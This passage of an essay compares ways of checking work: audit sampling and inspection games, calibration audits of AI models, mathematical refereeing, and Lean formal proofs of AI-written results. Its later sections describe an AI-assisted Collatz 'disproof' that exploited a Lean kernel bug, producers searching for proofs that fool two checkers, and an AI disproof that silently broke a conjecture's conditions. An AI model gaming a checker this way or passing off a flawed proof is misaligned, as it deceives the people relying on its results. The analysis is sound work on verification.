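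The same factor of 3 roughly matches what large firms do. The FRC entered one high-risk case into the seven firms' sample-size calculators, with a population of £31.5 million, a threshold of £1.2 million and no evidence from other tests. The factor gives 79 items, and the firms' calculators gave between 71 and 79.

If all 150 sampled dollars belong to correct invoices, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the receivables are overstated by no more than 3 × $333,333, or $1 million, which is the most she can tolerate. But suppose one $10,000 invoice should have been for $6,000. The $4,000 excess is 40% of the recorded amount, and she applies that percentage to the whole $333,333 interval to get a likely error of $133,333. That is well below $1 million, but her upper limit also rises. In one common method, this error adds 40% of 1.75 to the factor, raising it from 3 to 3.7. The limit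 becomes about $1.23 million, so the sample no longer supports the balance. If the entire invoice were fictitious, the limit would be about $1.58 million.

She can then test more invoices or ask the company to find and correct its errors. The PCAOB also expects her to ask what caused the error and whether she has trusted the company's controls too much. Fraud calls for a broader reassessment than an honest mistake. An auditor who expects an error can plan for it by using a larger sample. At two of the UK firms, teams testing a control that operates many times a day can allow for one failure if they test 40 items instead of 25.

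A sample of recorded invoices can't reveal a sale that the company never recorded. To look for unrecorded sales, an auditor has to sample from another source, such as the shipping documents.

### What auditors combine with sampling

Tests of controls show whether the company's own checks work. An auditor might take 25 payments and look for a manager's approval on each. A missing approval doesn't prove the payment was wrong, but it gives her less reason to trust the payments she hasn't examined. Some controls, such as having different people approve and make payments, leave no records to sample, so she has to watch people work and ask questions.

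In an outside confirmation, the auditor asks a bank or a customer to tell her the balance directly, so the company's staff cannot alter the reply. Confirmation is much better at exposing invented debts than at finding missing ones, since she only writes to customers who appear in the records. It also fails if the customer takes part in the fraud or agrees to the figure without checking it.

Analytical comparison tests a total without examining its parts. If a landlord has 400 flats that rent for about $1,000 a month, the rent for a year should be close to $4.8 million. A recorded figure of $6 million would need explaining, but the estimate is too rough to reveal a theft of $20,000. According to the FRC, firms that put numbers on this evidence usually assign it 40% to 60% confidence. In several of the audits it examined, teams had overestimated the evidence from other procedures and so sampled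 too few items.

Estimates raise a different problem. A company's pension liability depends on how long its former employees will live, which an auditor cannot confirm from an invoice. She may bring in an actuary, check the actuary's qualifications and independence, and test the employee data used in the calculation. She still relies on the actuary's judgement for the part she cannot assess, much as Hardwig's layman relies on an expert.

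### Software that tests every item

Software can now compare every recorded sale with its shipping record. In a 1998 letter to the *Journal of Accountancy*, the accountant Charles Chazen warned that testing everything could raise expectations of an audit to an unacceptable level.

US rules allow auditors to test whole populations but do not require it. The PCAOB amended its standards on audit evidence and on responding to risk, AS 1105 and AS 2301, for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Under the amended standards, an auditor who picks out items for investigation, with or without software, has to determine whether they indicate misstatements or weak controls. If she tests only selected items, she also has to consider whether the rest could contain a material misstatement. She has to evaluate the reliability of electronic information that the company received from outside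 and passed to her, because the company could have changed it.

Some commenters on the draft asked whether the auditor could stop if a test of the whole population flagged nothing. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) records that the PCAOB declined to give a general answer. The PCAOB gave the example of software that matches a company's invoiced and shipped quantities, where the auditor may still need to examine a sample of documents from outside the company, such as customers' orders and cash receipts. This seems right, since someone who invents a sale can also invent the shipment. A perfect match across a million sales could then be weaker evidence than a hundred payments traced to customers' bank accounts.

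The IAASB (2026), which writes the international auditing standards, proposed new versions of its standards on risk response, audit evidence and analytical procedures in August, with comments due by 15 December. It chose general principles over rules for particular technologies. The current standards require some direct testing of every material balance. AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), an Australian summary, reports that the proposals would drop this requirement. Auditors could sometimes rely on tests of controls alone, provided that the inherent risk was not high and the controls reduced the remaining risk to an acceptably low level. They would also have to evaluate, rather than just consider, the reliability of the information they use.

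Relying on controls alone would save work where the controls are good, but it would remove a second check if the auditor has misjudged them. The IAASB plans to finish the standards in late 2027, and they would take effect about 18 months after approval. It has also begun to publish guides to AI-enabled audit tools, but its *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* makes clear that these add no new requirements.

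### When the producer can predict the draw

The arithmetic of sampling assumes that wrong items are as likely to be picked as right ones. That assumption fails if a dishonest producer can guess what the auditor will pick. The FRC found teams that had recorded their selection as random when they had picked items haphazardly, without a random number generator. Others had examined everything above half of a set threshold without explaining why. The employee with the $9,900 payments got past this kind of rule.

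Random selection takes away that option, but it leaves open how often the auditor should check. The inspection game, which game theorists developed in the 1960s with arms-control treaties in mind, gives an answer. Cheating does not pay when

probability of detection × penalty > gain from cheating.

Suppose an employee could gain $10,000 from a false expense claim, but getting caught would cost him $200,000, including repayment and the loss of his job. If the auditor checks more than 5% of claims at random and always recognises a false one, the employee does better by staying honest. If she recognises only half of the false claims she checks, she has to check more than 10% to deter him.

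When an auditor decides afresh each time whether to check an employee's claim, neither of them can settle on a fixed choice. If he never cheats, checking wastes money, so she is tempted to stop. Once she stops, he has a reason to cheat. In equilibrium, both act at random. Suppose a check costs $100, catching a false claim saves the company $10,000, and the penalty is just large enough that checking 5% of claims makes cheating no better for him than honesty. She then checks 5% of claims and he cheats on 1%. If the penalty doubles, she needs to check only 2.5%, but he still cheats on 1%, because his rate depends on the cost of a check and the savings from catching a false claim, not on his penalty.

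She does much better if she can commit to a checking rate in advance. In the equilibrium, each claim costs the company $100 on average, whether in checks or in losses. If she announces that she will check 6% of claims and he believes her, he stops cheating and the cost falls to $6 a claim. This is an argument for fixing inspection rates by rule while keeping secret which claims will be checked.

Even checking every item won't deter someone whose gain from fraud exceeds the worst penalty, because the probability of detection can't exceed 1. If he stands to gain $50 million and the penalty is only as bad for him as losing $20 million, the checks have to catch the fraud before he gets the money. The inequality also applies only to producers who mind the penalty and weigh it sensibly, and not every employee does.

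### Errors the checker does not recognise

Drawing a wrong item helps only if the checker can tell it is wrong. If she recognises each error with probability d, she replaces the error rate p with p × d in the sample-size formula. With an error rate of 1%, she needs 598 items if she recognises half of the errors and 2,995 if she recognises a tenth of them.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that she is equally likely to recognize every error. Suppose instead that half of the errors are of a kind she always recognizes and half are of a kind she never does. A larger sample will give her a more precise estimate of the first kind but no information about the second. If the true error rate is 1%, she may report 0.5% with great confidence.

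The PCAOB includes such failures in "nonsampling risk" and says good planning and supervision can make it negligible. That is believable when the auditor compares an invoice with a bank entry, but much less so when she has to judge the value of an unusual financial contract, or when a reviewer has to judge an argument by someone far more able than herself.

### Rare errors

Sampling also works poorly when errors are rare but very harmful. If a company makes a million payments and ten of them could ruin it, a random sample of 299 has about a 0.3% chance of including any of the ten. Monetary-unit sampling helps if the dangerous payments are large, but a $200 payment to a sanctioned supplier could lead to an enormous fine. An auditor who knows what makes a payment dangerous can search for that feature, but otherwise she has to check nearly everything.

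AI systems that rarely make mistakes raise the same difficulty. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) argues that "better models are harder to audit". His result concerns calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. To measure calibration, an auditor needs labelled cases, whose correct answers she knows.

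Wang finds that random sampling requires about Lε/δ³ labelled cases, ignoring constant factors. ε is the model's error rate, δ is the desired precision, and L limits how sharply the calibration gap can change as the model's confidence changes. The table sets L to 1 and compares this sample size with that of discovery sampling.

| Error rate | Cases for a 95% chance of seeing an error | Cases to measure calibration to within the error rate | Cases to measure calibration to within 0.1 percentage points |
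|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 100 | 100 million |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1 million | 1 million |

The third column supports Wang's slogan, but the last column shows the opposite. A better model is harder to audit only if the auditor demands more precision as the model improves. She often should, because a calibration gap of one percentage point matters much more in a model that is wrong 0.1% of the time than in one that is wrong 10% of the time. But if the harm she can tolerate stays fixed, she needs fewer cases to audit a better model.

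Wang also finds that nobody can reliably detect a calibration gap as large as the error rate ε with fewer than about 1/ε labelled cases. This part is sound and agrees with the arithmetic of discovery sampling. With 1/ε cases, the auditor has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one error, and without any errors she has very little evidence for judging calibration.

His proposed remedy is less secure. He says that an auditor who chooses which confidence levels to test needs only about ε/δ² cases, regardless of L. The proof assumes that a limit on how fast the gap can change stops it from staying near zero over a wide range, but a small, constant gap satisfies any such limit. Choosing cases did reduce the errors in his tests of three language models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions, so the method may be useful in practice.

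Some of Wang's evidence against published rankings is also weaker than it looks. He says the differences between models are noise in 65% of MMLU subjects, but he compares gaps in accuracy with the margin for calibration. In professional law, which has 1,534 questions, the best of three models led by 4 percentage points. That lead is smaller than the calibration margin of 17.5 points but larger than the accuracy margin, which is about 2.3 points by his own formula.

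The labels may be the hardest part to get. Wang proves that no method can guarantee a good estimate of calibration from a model's answers and stated confidence alone, because a well-calibrated model and a badly calibrated one could produce identical output. His extension of this result to AI judges of any ability goes too far, since a judge that can work out the correct answers can supply the labels. If no judge can, someone else has to supply them. For a system that is wrong once in 10,000 answers, an auditor needs 29,956 labelled cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If each label takes an expert an hour, that is about 15 years of full-time work.

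## Interviews and case histories: how mathematicians judge proofs by reading

A mathematician who checks a paper for a journal usually samples it too, reading some steps of the proof closely and skimming the rest. But she picks the steps by judgement rather than at random, so she can't quantify her confidence as an auditor can.

In refereeing, a journal editor sends the manuscript to an expert, who advises on whether the result is new, interesting and correct. In principle the manuscript contains everything the referee needs to check the proof. She can repeat the argument by reading it, without repeating the search that led to it, whereas a biologist who referees an experiment cannot repeat it. In practice authors leave out steps they consider routine, because a proof with every step written out would be too long to follow. The referee has to fill in those steps or trust that she could.

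### What editors expect

*Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) reports on a questionnaire sent in March 2009 to 27 editors of mathematical journals, 13 of whom replied. Of the 11 who answered a question about checking proofs, six thought that a referee should check all of them in detail, and five thought that checking some was enough. One of the six added that he was happy when he found a referee who checked some. The editors expected a referee to spend from 5 to 80 hours checking correctness. On average, they estimated that 52.3% of referees do this well. That figure is less precise than it looks because it averages a few guesses, but editors who thought the checking reliable would probably not have guessed so low.

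For a much larger study, *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 87 editors and 8 publishing staff, and collected 100 technical reports by referees. His interviewees said they spent eight to ten hours on an average paper, though one remembered spending about six weeks on nothing else. Most journals ask only one referee to check the proofs, because the work is so slow that editors see a second check as a waste. Leading journals often ask a senior mathematician whether the result matters and a younger one whether it is right. Editors hold the author responsible for any mistakes, and want the referee to be fairly confident that the result is true. One editor said the author was 100% responsible and the referee 85%.

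The philosopher Line Edslev Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians about their refereeing and, as Greiffenhagen reports, found that they did not usually check every detail. She nevertheless argued that one referee is enough to judge whether a proof is valid, given how mathematicians read and use each other's work. Seven interviews can explain why referees are comfortable with this arrangement, but they can't show how many wrong proofs referees accept.

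### What referees do instead of checking every line

Greiffenhagen's interviewees start by looking for the outline of the argument. They then go to the steps they wouldn't know how to do themselves, often a key lemma, an intermediate result on which the rest depends. One interviewee has already worked on a well-known question and knows where the difficulty must lie, so they open a 70-page paper on it at page 37. Referees also slow down when a result seems too strong for the methods used, or when the writing suddenly becomes less detailed.

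A referee can also try special cases. If an author claimed that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, she could refute him with n = 40, which gives 1,681, or 41 times 41. But every value from 0 to 39 gives a prime, so a referee who stopped at 39 would have 40 confirmations of a false claim. Similarly, a conflict with known results proves that something is wrong, though not necessarily in the new paper, but agreement with them does not show that the proof works.

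Referees do more or less of this depending on the author's record, which is one of Goldman's kinds of evidence. An editor told Geist and colleagues that almost nothing needs checking in some papers by well-known authors. Greiffenhagen found that referees limit this trust to the author's own specialty and read papers by new PhDs more strictly. In interviews reported in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged six arguments that the researchers attributed to either mathematicians or undergraduates. Their verdicts on identical arguments depended on the supposed author. This may be fair, because a missing step in a student's work may mean that the student couldn't do it. But a referee who gives experts the benefit of the doubt will tend to miss their mistakes.

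When referees can't see how one line of a proof leads to the next, they ask the author to explain the gap. They find such gaps more often than plain mistakes, which are rare. Nick Katz, a referee of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, emailed Wiles questions throughout a summer. Wiles answered most of them easily, but one exposed a fundamental flaw, which he later repaired with Richard Taylor. Katz had missed the flaw when he heard Wiles lecture on the proof earlier.

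### Errors that nobody has counted

Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought serious mistakes in published papers were rare, but they could only know about mistakes that someone had found. Most are found when a mathematician, often the author, tries to use the result. One interviewee withdrew a paper from *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading journal, after finding in the galley proofs a serious error that the referee had missed. A mistake in a paper that nobody uses may never be found. The interviews also covered strong journals more than weak ones, and some editors suspected that weaker journals hardly referee papers at all.

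Other figures are little help in estimating how many published papers contain errors. An editor of *Mathematical Reviews* once said, partly as a joke, that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed. In 1935 Maurice Lecat published a list of about 500 errors by 330 mathematicians, but a list of errors can't give a rate without a count of the papers checked. Researchers would have to check every step in a random sample of papers to measure the rate. They could test referees by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many the referees catch.

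Geist and colleagues measured something easier, whether referees agree. Since journals usually ask only one, they used data from eight conferences, one in mathematics and seven in theoretical computer science, which also consists largely of theorems. Their measure was Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two referees agree on 80% of papers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. Geist and colleagues counted ratings one category apart, such as "accept" and "borderline", as half an agreement. Kappa was 0.78 for the mathematics conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 for the computer science conferences. It averaged 0.13 for two neuroscience journals and two information-science conferences.

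Mathematical referees therefore seem to agree unusually often, but they were agreeing on whether to accept a paper, which also depends on whether it is interesting. Conference referees may say in their reports that they did not check the details. Two referees who trust the same famous author can agree without either having read the proof.

### Whether more readers help

Many mathematicians will not build on a theorem they haven't checked themselves until several experts say they have checked it. Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen argue in *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) that this is sensible because experts check in different ways. One may recompute an example while another compares the result with a theorem of her own, so each expert who finds nothing wrong makes a serious error less likely. In Goldman's formula, a second reader adds evidence if she could have caught what the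 first one missed.

Errors can survive in a proof that many people have read, because readers don't check every step. In *Univalent Foundations* (2014), Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, gave an example from his own work. He had written a paper in 1992–93 that other results came to depend on, and several groups studied it in seminars and used it. He discovered that a key lemma was false only when he lectured on the material in 1999–2000, while Pierre Deligne, another eminent mathematician, took notes and checked every step. He replaced the lemma with a weaker one that was enough for all the applications. He concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct.

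A hypothetical example shows how much such a blind spot matters. Suppose each reader has a 50% chance of missing a serious error. If readers miss errors independently, five readers will all miss it about 3% of the time. Now suppose that one error in five lies in a passage that every reader skips because it looks standard, and that each reader independently misses 37.5% of the others. A single reader still misses half of all errors, but five readers together miss about 21%, and a hundred would still miss 20%.

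So having at least one reader who checks what the others take for granted matters more than having many readers. Deligne added a great deal because he checked every step, whatever its author's reputation.

Even a reader who finds a problem may not settle the matter. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that the main result of a 1989 paper by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov could not be true. He offered a counterexample but could not say where their proof went wrong, so the mistake might have been his. Voevodsky remained sure until 2013 that he and Kapranov were right. Meanwhile, other researchers stopped using the result, but nobody publicly challenged Voevodsky and Kapranov about it.

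### Three proofs that strained the system

The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space, the share filled by the usual pyramid of oranges on a market stall. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof consisting of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most prestigious journals, gave it to a panel of 12 referees, who ran a seminar on it. After about four years their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of it. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that the referees had run out of energy.

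The 99% figure came from a kind of sampling. MacPherson said the referees had checked many separate statements, some of which took weeks, and had found every one correct. That was good evidence that Hales was careful and that few of his statements were wrong. But a statement they hadn't checked could still be wrong, and the conclusion might depend on it. The *Annals* published the text of the proof in 2005. Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, so he organised a computer check, which later confirmed the theorem.

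The classification of finite simple groups strained the system in another way. Groups describe symmetries, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. Under the classification, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The proof runs to more than 10,000 pages by about 100 authors. Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the effort, announced in 1983 that it was complete. But one large case, the "quasithin" groups, rested on a long, unfinished manuscript that Geoffrey Mason never published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a new proof of more than 1,200 pages.

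Referees of the published papers could have done their work perfectly and still missed this gap, because each judged one manuscript and the problem was a manuscript that had not reached a journal. Auditors have the same difficulty with unrecorded sales. A few specialists knew that the case was incomplete, but mathematicians elsewhere who relied on the announcement had no easy way to find out.

When Aschbacher and Smith filled the gap in the classification, the list of groups did not change. Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, distinguishes flawed proofs whose plan is robust enough to repair from accepted proofs that turn out to be fundamentally wrong. The classification was repairable, and so was the proof that used Voevodsky's false lemma. Experts often rely on this robustness when they forgive a gap, but until someone repairs the proof, they are predicting that it can be repaired.

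In the third case, experts could not agree on whether the proof had a gap. The abc conjecture is about sums a + b = c of whole numbers with no common factor. It says that the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c is rarely much smaller than c. One exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5 and their product is only 30. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, totalling more than 500 pages, in which he claimed to prove the conjecture using a theory he had developed largely alone. Few people were willing to spend the months or years needed to learn the theory.

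Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, leading experts in neighbouring fields, spent several days discussing the papers with Mochizuki in Kyoto in March 2018. They concluded that the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper had a gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory by treating copies of certain objects as the same when his argument required keeping them distinct. A Kyoto journal published the papers in 2021. Mochizuki was its chief editor, but the journal said he had taken no part in handling them. Scholze and many other number theorists continued to reject the proof.

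This case casts some doubt on whether two experts can narrow a dispute to one inference that a judge can assess, as Irving and colleagues hoped AI debaters would. Scholze and Stix identified the step they objected to, but a judge would still have had to learn enough of the theory to settle the point in dispute, which was which objects may be treated as the same. Someone outside the field could not rely on the journal's verdict with much confidence either, because the referees were anonymous and the critics had given their reasons publicly.

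### The readers of an AI disproof

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made about a problem he posed in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid with unit spacing give 12 such pairs, and a large square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a grid that does slightly better and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. He thought that for any exponent greater than 1, the maximum number of pairs is less than n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. The model proved that for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

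*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, gives a shorter version of the proof and its nine authors' reactions to it. Their checks were not equivalent, and the geometers who had worked on the problem for decades were mostly not the people best able to read its solution. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood had that background but had never heard of the problem. Two OpenAI researchers asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the part of number theory it used, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct.

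The group also reworked the proof. The model's argument controlled the behaviour of many prime numbers at once, and Sawin saw that one was enough. The published version also uses a simpler sequence of number systems than the model chose. By rebuilding the proof in a somewhat different way, the mathematicians could find out whether it depended on the details of the original, which a reader may not discover by only following the steps. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a later computer formalisation that also confirmed the argument, taking two older theorems as given.

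According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI solicited the companion paper, so it had a hand in choosing the checkers. That matters less here than it would in an audit, because the proof is public and any number theorist can look for a mistake. It matters more for judging how reliable the model is. Wood pointed out that the result does not show how often AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong. She expects that in many cases it will be easier for an AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and she thinks mathematicians are not ready for this.

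The proof was also convenient to check. Victor Wang, another author, noted that the final version takes only a few pages for someone with a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory. He thought people might have been less willing to spend time on the details if it had been a bit longer. The Kepler referees worked for years and still stopped before they had finished checking.

One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that for certain papers, perhaps five people in the world can follow all the details. If each of those five read six papers a year, they could give 30 papers one reader each, or six papers five readers each. A famous result will attract readers anyway, but AI systems can now produce new results much faster than specialists can read them. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) collects AI counterexamples to a range of conjectures from that year alone, and mentions another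 document with ten results from an OpenAI model. It also notes that a claimed disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture is reportedly invalid. The AI had used a group with an infinite centre, which the conjecture does not allow, and had not mentioned it. A specialist with time to check the proof might spot that error in minutes.

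## Case histories: proofs that only a computer has read in full

A proof assistant would have caught that mistake too, provided whoever typed in the Connes conjecture had included the condition on the centre. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. That takes so many steps that people leave the checking to a computer.

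### What the computer checks

A Lean user first writes the specification, which for a theorem is its exact statement in Lean's formal language. She then writes the proof, mostly with short commands called tactics, such as "use induction on n". Lean expands the tactics into a proof term, a long derivation that contains every step. The kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid, checks this term against the rules of logic. The tactics never reach the kernel, as *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains.

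To prove in Lean that the first n odd numbers add up to n², a user can start with the induction tactic, which splits the problem in two. She then has to show that the sum of no numbers is 0, and that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)². Another tactic does the algebra, which the proof term spells out one law at a time. Lean's kernel checks this term and would reject it if a faulty tactic had misapplied a law. An AI can therefore try thousands of tactics without making the check less reliable, as long as the kernel has no bugs.

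Most Lean proofs also build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) points out that a proof can use any number of library theorems without requiring more trust, because each has its own checked proof. Definitions do require trust. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) gives the example of a proof assistant that defines integer multiplication incorrectly. The kernel could then approve a theorem that appears to be about multiplication but is about something else.

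The checker has to trust the statement, the definitions behind it, the kernel and a few axioms. She can ignore the rest, which is usually nearly all of the code.

### From map colouring to Fermat's Last Theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to a finite set of configurations, which a computer checked because no person could have done so by hand. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) recounts the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko's objection that accepting this proof let an empirical element into mathematics. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that the kernel of the proof assistant Coq could check in full. A sceptic could then trust a general kernel that other people were using for other theorems, rather than a program written for this one.

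The computer check of the Kepler conjecture, which Hales called Flyspeck, began in 2003 and ended in 2014. It took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines.

In December 2020 Peter Scholze challenged the Lean community to check one of his own theorems. He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof and still had "some small lingering doubts", according to a presentation by Lean's developers. Johan Commelin led the team that completed the check, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in July 2022. They checked and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and made only minor corrections. None of them had to keep the whole argument in mind, because Lean recorded what remained to be proved at each point.

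Until recently people had to translate every proof into Lean by hand, but in 2026 AI took over much of that work. In September Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines. AI code is often longer than necessary, so the line count makes the achievement look bigger than it is. Math Inc.'s formalisation of a theorem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions was later pruned from 500,000 lines to about 200,000.

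### The Riemann hypothesis, without a paper

Experts had been reading the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for 30 years when Claude translated it, but the Riemann hypothesis had no accepted proof to translate.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2. If he was right, the count of primes up to any number stays as close as possible to its expected value.

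On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note and the Lean archive. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that volunteers who unpacked the archive found 175,187 files with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge had drafted a prose version with Claude, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

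His note does give the rough idea. Stepanov's method, which proves a similar hypothesis about curves over finite number systems, uses polynomials that vanish to a high order at many points. Such polynomials have no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive suggestion of imitating the method with a very long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn highly symmetric functions of one kind into another. The archive also contains a proof of the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

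Anthropic had made its stock-market debut the day before, so someone judging the proof by its producer's interests would have been wary. Alpöge called the cynical interpretation of the timing false. The people who checked the proof didn't need to know whether he was right. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the results as they came in. By 16:43 UTC on the day of the release, the whole archive had compiled on his machine. Lean's kernel had accepted every file by about 18:17, and three independently written kernels had accepted the proof by 22:00. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the following afternoon.

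### Buzzard's four questions

The certification followed a list that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published nine days earlier in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He wanted people to ask four questions about any Lean proof, particularly one written by an AI. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does the code prove the formal statement? Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

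Alpöge took the statement from Mathlib. It fits on one line, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it before his proof existed. The vetting was necessary. Fukui says that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early version depended on the value of the zeta function at 1. The function has no value there, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere, and nobody had deliberately chosen this one. If it had been zero, the Riemann hypothesis in Lean would have been false for a silly reason. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes 1 anyway.

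Sutherland also combined the proof with an earlier formal result linking the hypothesis to Robin's inequality, which limits how large the sum of a number's divisors can be. Because the inequality doesn't mention the zeta function, the link would probably have been impossible to prove if Mathlib had defined that function wrongly.

Code of this size can be hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, he put the 13 million lines in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. His computer then ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims until he saw the code compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people reported that they had compiled the Riemann proof's archive and obtained the same finished proof.

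Code that compiles may still prove a different statement, because its author can redefine a term somewhere in the 17 million lines. The program Comparator guards against this. Someone other than the author writes a challenge file containing the statement and a gap for the proof, and Comparator checks whether the submitted proof fills the gap. De Moura's *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* gives a toy challenge that asks for a number and a proof that it is greater than 37. One solution is 38. Someone who redefined "greater than" and submitted 12 would fail, because Comparator uses the challenge's definitions. Comparator also lists the axioms a proof may use. The Riemann challenge file imported only Mathlib, and both Comparator and a second program confirmed that the proof matched the challenge.

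According to Lean's documentation, Comparator's guarantee assumes a correct kernel, which leads to Buzzard's last question. Sutherland exported the finished proof as a 62-gigabyte file of inert data, so that no code hidden in the archive could interfere with the checkers. The independent kernel nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, accepted it in about three. An older version of con-leche returned no verdict because it did not support one kind of definition in the proof.

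Some checks were still running when the proof was certified. The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but Maier reports that the kernel was still checking the full export the next morning. It had already accepted the files one by one, so the discrepancy was small.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein ran six kernels on the shorter proof, and all six accepted it (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

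### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, written with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

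The disproof of the Collatz conjecture was worthless because it relied on a bug in Lean's kernel. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean allows nested types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. When the kernel processed certain nested types, it dropped some of their parameters without checking them. A producer could put a meaningless expression in one of those parameters and derive a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the same trick would have "proved" the conjecture just as easily.

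Nanoda did check those parameters, but its older version had an unrelated bug that made it accept certain malformed expressions. Kumar's proof placed one of these expressions where Lean's kernel wasn't checking. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda report.

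If two checkers each independently miss one honest mistake in 10,000, both will miss only one in 100 million. That calculation doesn't apply to a producer who searches for a flawed proof that both will accept. The search succeeds if it finds a suitable pair of bugs, however rarely honest mistakes would trigger either one. A third checker, lean4lean, would not have helped, because its author had copied this part of the design, including the bug, from Lean's kernel.

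The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same category as malicious ones. This may be too harsh a description of how AI systems behave, since Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen one try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. But it is a sensible rule for checkers, who may already have accepted a false proof by the time they see such an attempt.

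### Checkers that come with proofs

Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug on 28 July, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour. But AI had become good at finding such bugs, and fixing them one at a time would not show that none remained. Breitner, who works on Lean, wanted a checker with a proof that it could never accept a false theorem. Claude wrote the checker, con-leche, and its proof under his close supervision, and Lean began to include it in October.

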